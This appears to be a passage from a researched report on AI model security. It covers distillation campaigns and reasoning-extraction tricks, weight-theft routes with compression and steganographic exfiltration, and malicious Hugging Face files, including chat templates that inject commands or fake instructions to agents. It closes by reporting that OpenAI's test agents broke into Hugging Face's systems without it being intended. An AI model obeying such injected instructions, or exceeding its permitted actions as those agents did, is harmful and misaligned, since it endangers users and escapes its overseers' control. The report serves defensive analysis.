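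The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. Some of the advisory's other evidence comes from the companies, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already reported in February. The advisory shows that three agencies find the accusations credible, possibly for classified reasons, but outsiders can't treat it as fully independent confirmation.

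The agencies recommend that US developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and aggregators, since a campaign spread over many services may look small on each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed to share information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

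The remaining, more controversial recommendation is that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by making the reasoning shallower, without telling them. The change is kept secret because a distiller who knew about it could open another account. But SecureWorld notes that a company with heavy legitimate use, or a researcher running a large benchmark, can look much like a distiller. Such a customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

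### Detecting distillation and hiding the reasoning

A single distillation prompt usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning, which many honest customers might also want. The request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Detection software therefore has to compare accounts, and its results for any one account are seldom certain. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, said that developers' efforts against misuse in general have had mixed success and involve a trade-off with ease of use.

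Developers have had more measurable success in protecting their models' reasoning. They typically show customers only a summary, and distillers try to trick the model into revealing the full reasoning. A program that uses an API often sends the whole conversation back with each request, so a distiller can rewrite earlier messages and try again until the model repeats its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's API now discards any protected reasoning that follows an edited message. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

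Anthropic took a similar approach. According to 许, API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history of the newest Claude models. A classifier also blocks tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Since late September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. The company estimates that these measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the distillation it recognises.

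Attackers may have other ways to reach the hidden reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October 2026 that researchers at the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. An attacker could then extract hidden reasoning through the least protected model that can read it. Anthropic now prevents its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

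These defences also harm honest customers. Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million harmless ones, and customers pay for those requests. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it can delay someone from stopping an agent before it does damage.

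### China's reply and the accusers' interests

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. They described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models.

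The US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to fake accounts, evaded restrictions and broken terms of use, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address. The charge of double standards is also weaker than it sounds, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, expressly allows distillation. The ministry's complaint that the advisory offers little proof is stronger.

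Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have a stake in the outcome, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic already supported US controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for them. If Chinese laboratories catch up by copying, their progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic was urging the government in July to tighten the controls. However, distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away, which a company would be unlikely to do if it had invented the problem. Nobody outside the developers, their resellers and the laboratories has the records to settle the matter.

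### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The three agencies' phrase "critical core" implies that the six companies could not have built their models without distillation. Other analysts make weaker claims. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists distillation, chip smuggling and renting hardware abroad among the ways Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of computing power. An analysis in Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to US performance with far less computing power.

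SCSP compared the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate figures, the US lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that such figures cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering advances. The dates suggest that distillation can't explain most of the narrowing, unless a lot of earlier distillation went unreported. The agencies trace the earliest campaign to late 2024 and most of the others to the middle of 2025 or later, after the lead had reached its smallest. Distillation could still explain why the Chinese laboratories have stayed close since.

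The new defences may provide a better test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the developers have blocked most distillation, laboratories that depended on it should fall behind during 2027.

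### Which laws a distiller breaks

In its February report, Anthropic alleges violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions but cites no statute. Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The developer can close the account and sue for its losses, but to recover them it has to find out who was behind a false name and then enforce a judgment against a company in China.

Trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Answers that a developer sells to millions of customers fit this requirement poorly, though hidden reasoning fits it better. According to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), it is also hard to prove that a rival model got its abilities from the collected outputs.

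The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to obtain information from a computer do not break this law by doing so for a forbidden purpose. It is therefore doubtful that the Act covers a paying customer who trains a model on the answers they receive, though it is more likely to cover someone who returns under a false identity after a ban. According to Huxiu, suspects abroad are hard to prosecute in any case.

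Copyright probably helps least. US law protects only works with a human author, which excludes text a model generated by itself, and developers commonly assign any rights in the output to the customer. US developers would also be in an awkward position if they argued that training on someone else's text is theft. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that they are defending lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment.

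### Bills, sanctions and the missing duty

The most developed proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in April. It would define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the attacker also evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer that purpose from signs much like those Anthropic relied on: the volume of queries, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and timing that matches another model's development schedule.

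Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the President could freeze their property in the United States. A committee of officials would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed companies. As introduced, the bill requires the Entity List decision only for attacks identified after the government completes a first assessment, so the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 alone would not require one.

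The bill is aimed at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign company that carries out a model extraction attack. A European vendor that built its CV-ranking tool by training on a US model's answers, against the developer's terms of service, would seem to qualify. Those terms would then help determine who can face sanctions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction (Congressional Budget Office, 2026, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it and to add the laboratories to the Entity List. US officials had threatened sanctions by July, but as of mid-October they had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List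 over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). None of the three US developers is known to have sued any of the six companies over distillation.

These measures all target the attacker, and none would require a US developer to prevent distillation. The agencies' advisory only makes recommendations, and the House bill would let developers share information voluntarily. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which CyberScoop reported on in October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on defending against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to write a definition of a distillation attack that excludes ordinary sharing between developers.

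Commercial incentives don't fill this gap, because defences are expensive and turn away paying customers. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier, and warns that one developer's precautions achieve little if distillers can switch to a rival's less protected model.

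## Theft of model weights from the developer's own computers

Someone who copies the weight files gets the whole model at once, while a distiller needs thousands of accounts and months of queries and gets only the skills its prompts covered. As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that outsiders stole a leading model's weights. Two prominent models leaked, but through people who had been given access to them.

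### What a thief gains

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use, and a thief avoids the cost of producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which they may be able to infer from the files. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $5 would buy at least 750,000 words.

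The hardware needed to run a stolen model excludes some thieves. A terabyte of weights, which RAND considered a realistic size for a leading model, would require 13 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a government could obtain those chips and use the model as much as it liked. The developer would not see the prompts and could not cut off access by closing an account. It could not recall the file either, because anyone with a copy can make more.

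The thief also avoids the safeguards. The programs that screen prompts and answers stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can undo the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies.

### Known leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the weights soon spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop reported that one person used Meta's code repository to ask the company to add the link to its page. Meta said it aimed to share such models with researchers who could help evaluate them.

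The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way in January 2024. A model of unknown origin, "Miqu", appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, LLaMA's openly released successor. It still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it.

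Neither leak required breaking into Meta's or Mistral's computers. A developer that shares copies of its model weights depends on every recipient to keep them secure and not pass them on.

The best-known criminal case involved secrets about the chips and data-centre systems that run Google's models, not the models' weights. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding took documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison,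 but in September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus one day, with a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Several other incidents exposed something less than the weights:

- In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the hacker is not believed to have reached any training data or algorithms.
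- In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
- Also in 2026, a group gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only selected companies were supposed to have. TechYes' *Anthropic Claude Mythos breach humiliation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the group guessed the model's online location and used one member's access as a contractor. Anthropic could cut off that kind of access, whereas it could not cut off a stolen copy.

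The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of it from press reports the next year. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A theft of weights would be especially easy to miss because the developer's copy keeps working.

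### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights. Many are familiar from other kinds of hacking, such as phishing for passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others need no hacking, such as bribing or threatening an employee, placing an agent in a job at the company, or finding a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. A $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a computer. The list also includes armed break-ins, military takeover, model extraction and distillation.

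The experts estimated which attackers could manage each route. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
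| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices, eight layers |

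The levels are cumulative, and a strong defence against one route doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. An encrypted server is little help if an engineer has a second copy of the weights on a laptop. RAND found that eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

The experts mostly agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also stressed that the lists of measures are rough guides, not a standard for certifying companies.

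### The level developers have reached

Without certificates, outsiders have to rely on estimates and on what the companies disclose. The SL5 Task Force works on ways to reach the top level. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, one of its co-leaders guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures. In July 2026 a follow-up report from RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI systems automate much of AI research.

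Anthropic has disclosed more about its security than most developers. In May 2025 it introduced protections called ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy that is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Anthropic said they were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, which would put them no higher than SL3 on RAND's scale. They included two-party authorisation, so that no employee could take certain sensitive actions alone, and controls on which software staff could run. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy extends the protection to insider threats and recommends SL4 to the industry.

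Google DeepMind's safety framework also recommends security levels, from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. It reserves SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, which is critical of the developers, objects that the framework lacks the details that would make the plan credible.

A company's security level can also fall without any change in its defences. RAND defined the levels by what attackers could do in 2024, and AI models have since become very good at hacking. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours now. With such models, criminals may be able to use attack routes that RAND's experts thought only states could manage. rud.is' *Anthropic's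 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that offensive hacking drove more of the changes in Anthropic's report than any other subject, and lists the report's appendix on weight security among the parts affected.

### Fewer people and sealed hardware

The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. An outsider who steals an employee's password can do much the same damage, so giving fewer people access helps against both. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the data they can take out. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

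Everyone else would use the model through an interface that resists copying. Such an interface is hard to build, because an engineer could copy the whole model with a function that looks up a single weight, by calling it once for every weight. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and studying how models work need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change their methods.

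Confidential computing is designed to protect weights while a model is running. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and while they travel between machines, but a server normally has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can then read them. With confidential computing, the decryption key stays inside a sealed area of the chip that even the server's administrator cannot look into. The chip runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and this code outputs only the model's answers.

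RAND reported an overwhelming consensus that this would be a major improvement. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for large-scale use on graphics chips, and existing versions did not withstand physical tampering. Even a perfect version would not stop distillation, which uses only the model's answers.

### Limits on outgoing data

A data centre has to send answers to its customers, but text answers are far smaller than a leading model's weights. Developers can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

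The time needed to steal model weights is the file size divided by the transfer speed. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so an intruder who started on Friday evening could finish before Sunday. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same file takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, which gives the developer almost four months to notice.

However, the thief may not need the full terabyte. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND warns that a copy with 4 bits per weight can still perform decently. Many large models also consist partly of "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which process any one token). RAND thinks stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to get dangerous capabilities. Together, these two methods would cut the amount of data to steal to a sixteenth.

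A thief can also compress the weights much further than a normal user would, because the compressed version doesn't have to run. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) sorted small groups of weights into clusters and stored only a code for each group's cluster, then did the same with the remaining errors. This compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They then unpacked the rough copy and repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. After the repair, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% below the original model's. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

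For a terabyte of 16-bit weights, the savings would look like this:

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 MB a second | Time at 100 kB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 7 hours | 29 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, or 16-fold compression | 62.5 GB | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| 160-fold compression | 6.25 GB | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

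The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a Llama model with 70 billion weights because the compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but that closeness does not show that a repaired copy would work. Their test on a 7-billion-weight model gave a weaker result. With 1.52 bits per weight and a much shorter repair, the copy scored 48.5% on the general-knowledge test, compared with the roughly 70% that Qwen's developers reported for the original.

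Shorter thefts are also less likely to be noticed. Brown and colleagues assume the defender has the same chance p of detecting the thief each day, so the thief escapes detection for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 2%, a thief who needs 116 days has about a 10% chance of finishing, compared with about 87% for one who needs 7 days.

An intruder who controls the server can hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, so checking that outgoing data looks normal isn't enough. For example, the server could choose between two equally suitable words to send a 0 or a 1 to a fake customer, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning the model on a separate, trusted machine. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number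 called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the second machine should pick the same tokens except for small differences caused by rounding, so words chosen to carry hidden data would stand out.

In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, this check limited an attacker to using less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. But the checking machine also needs the weights, which gives the developer another copy to protect.

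How strict the limit should be is contentious. For SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes a second. RAND also advises developers to assume that a usable copy is at least ten times smaller than the original. A year's allowance would then cover at least half of a usable copy, a much thinner margin than 5% suggests. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would be very effective and barely affect legitimate use. Others thought they would seriously harm customers and still fail. As a compromise, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send a few bits of guidance to a weaker model, which would write the full answer and would not be subject to the limit.

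Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of its ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company expects the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, which implies that they weren't low enough yet in May 2025. The work had a more immediate benefit, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

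Network limits don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive. They also give small models little protection. If the CV-ranking tool used a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, its file would be 14 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in 23 minutes at 10 megabytes a second, or in 39 hours at 100 kilobytes a second.

In case a theft succeeds, Brown and colleagues favour putting a watermark in the weights, which takes few resources and can show where a stolen copy came from. The watermark helps the owner most if the law offers a remedy.

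### What trade secret law asks of the owner

Under US federal law and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, weights can be trade secrets only if they are valuable because they are secret and their owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. An owner who meets both conditions can sue the thief, and anyone who knowingly uses the stolen copy, for damages or a court order to stop. Deliberate theft of a trade secret can also be a crime in the United States, so prosecutors in the Ding case had to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its documents.

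Whether secrecy measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances. The vendor of the ranking tool would probably meet the standard if it limited access to its weights, kept logs and had its staff sign confidentiality agreements. If former contractors could still open the folder, a court might well find that there was no trade secret to steal. Protection normally survives sharing a model with a customer in confidence, but not wide publication. After LLaMA spread across the internet, Meta might still have had a claim against whoever leaked it, but it would have struggled to argue that the weights were secret when strangers downloaded them.

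Trade secret law gives developers a reason to secure their weights but doesn't require them to. A developer that leaves its weights unguarded only weakens its own claim against a thief. The reasonable steps needed to preserve that claim fall far short of SL4, and can still fail to stop a foreign intelligence service. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, trade secret law would give the hospital no claim against the developer. A duty to secure the weights for the public's sake has to come from other laws, and a few legislatures have begun to write one for the most capable models.

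## Malicious model files on Hugging Face and the July 2026 break-in

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could have its weights stolen, but it could also let an attacker in through the model it downloads at the start. Hugging Face, the likely source, had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. A repository is a folder that keeps earlier versions of its files, and anyone with an account can publish one. Besides the weights, it usually holds a configuration file that describes the model's design, and often some Python code and a template for formatting conversations. An attacker can use any of these to run code on a downloader's computer, or to trick the downloader into running it.

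### Weight files that contain instructions

Python programmers have long saved their models with pickle, a standard Python tool that can store almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, such as "make a list", "put these numbers in it" and "call this function". Loading the file carries out the instructions in order. The function might build a table of weights, or it might run an attacker's command on the operating system with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* notes that the hub's own documentation warns of this danger.

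*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a malicious model examined in May 2026. Loading the model's weights in a controlled test opened a command shell, gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The model also collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and access keys. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

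Hugging Face's scanners miss some malicious pickles. heise online describes two harmful models that passed the hub's checks. Two of the scanners found no problem, and a third, Picklescan, apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. ReversingLabs, a security firm, found that Picklescan could not properly scan broken pickle files. A broken file can still do damage because Python runs the instructions at the beginning before it reaches the fault. Picklescan also relied on a list of forbidden functions, and researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found dangerous functions missing from it.

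Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file starts with a table that gives the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loading software copies into memory. The format can't encode an instruction to call a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading software to run code.

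Safetensors does not show whether the weights are the right ones, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model. The format also protects only the weight file, so a repository that uses it can still contain a malicious Python script or template.

### Repositories that come with their own code

A new model may have an architecture that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, does not yet support. The library therefore lets the model's designers include their own Python files, and the configuration file gives their location. The library runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Some legitimate models need it, so users can get into the habit of turning it on without reading the code.

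Some attackers ask people to run a script. On 7 May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on the hub, with a description copied almost word for word (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). Its loading script fetched and ran a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The repository was among the hub's most popular at the time and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that the download count may have been inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository seemed to be automatically generated.

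On 24 November the security firm JFrog reported a campaign that combined bundled code, pickle files and a template. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the fake model, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Instead of weights, the model contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, and two pickle files held the same code. Its chat template was designed to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates.

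Up-to-date software would have stopped two of these routes. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has by default refused pickles that do more than load weights. Transformers blocks the template by processing it in a restricted environment. But some servers process templates without that restriction, and neither protection helps a user who has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

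The program collected secrets from the server's environment variables and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Companies that run downloaded models normally let their servers contact the site, so the upload would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, called ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The person directing the agent remains unidentified. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning because there were no pickle files to detect.

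Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent's mistake exposed this attack unusually quickly, and an operator who avoided that mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A language model continues a single stretch of text, so software must turn a conversation into one string, with markers that show who wrote each part. A chat template is a short program, usually written in the Jinja language, that does this for every message. People who run models on their own computers often use the GGUF format, which can pack the weights and the template into one file, as Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio then apply the template automatically, and most users never see it.

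In July 2025 Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* showed that an attacker could take a good model, add instructions to its template and publish the result. In the CV-ranking tool, a poisoned template could add an instruction to give the highest score to any CV containing the trigger phrase. This would have the same effect as a backdoor in the weights, but the attacker would not have to train anything. The template adds its text after the vendor's software has checked the CV, so a filter on incoming text would not catch the added instruction. An attacker can also make the hub's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

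Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, followed this up with tests on 18 models and four programs for running them. Fogel stresses that the attack requires no access to the model's training, no control of the victim's servers and no bug in the software.

By November 2026, attackers were using poisoned templates to spread malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

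ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models expected soon. The other two held "uncensored" models, which are existing models with their refusals removed. Such models are common on the hub, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) puts the number in July at over 6,500. Mir2k had attached a Windows program to the end of each of its model files, after the weights, where software that runs the model never reads.

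The templates were clean for four days. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the models begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Pasting that line into a terminal would extract the hidden program from the model file and run it. The program let the attacker control the computer remotely. It could also steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam pictures, target cryptocurrency wallets, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

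The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small model. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the model's template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This worked only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

Just loading the model was harmless in both campaigns, because the attackers needed a person or an agent to run a command. A malicious pickle file runs its code as soon as someone loads it unsafely.

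### What a count of five can show

Malspark found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, but it was looking for a narrow class of attack. According to ThreatRoundup, it parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, so at most about 17% of the repositories could have supplied a template. Its scanning tool also checks for extra data after the weights in GGUF files. This search would not find a malicious pickle, a Python script that steals keys, or a backdoor in the weights.

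The scan also covers only one day, 26 November, two days after Hugging Face disabled the repositories in JFrog's report. A day earlier, Mir2k's templates would still have looked clean, although the files already contained the hidden programs.

*Canary*, an audit of chat templates in GGUF models, found 24 malicious ones in 185,000 models and reports no false positives. That is nearly five times Malspark's count from a smaller collection. The counts may differ because *Canary* includes templates that secretly change a model's answers, while all five of Malspark's models were meant to run a command on someone's computer. Hugging Face may also have removed some of the 24 before Malspark's count.

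Scans for a wider range of problems find far more. Protect AI, a security firm that works with Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That would be just over 1% of models, though the four million probably includes several versions of the same models, since the hub has fewer public repositories than that. But an "issue" can be an unusual function in a harmless old pickle file, and a firm that sells scanning has little reason to define the term narrowly. The number of malicious models on the hub probably lies between Malspark's five, which are confirmed attacks of one kind, and Protect AI's 51,700, which are models that need a closer look. These scans can't narrow the range much further.

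The number of victims is also hard to determine. The figure of more than 2,400 in Düzgün's title is a count of downloads. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of these, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it. Later users still had to paste the command into a terminal. Security scanners also download models. The number of infected computers was therefore probably much smaller, though nobody has published an estimate.

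Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) by the German site KIberblick. But that day KIberblick found a file identical to one of timdedid's in Ollama's own model library, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a malicious model from one hub leaves any copies on other hubs and on the computers of people who already have it.

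### What OpenAI's agents reached inside Hugging Face

Users who download models only from publishers they trust still depend on Hugging Face to deliver the files those publishers uploaded. An intruder with enough control of the hub could replace a popular model for everyone who downloads it, and the page would still show the trusted publisher's name.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the models' actions as unintended.

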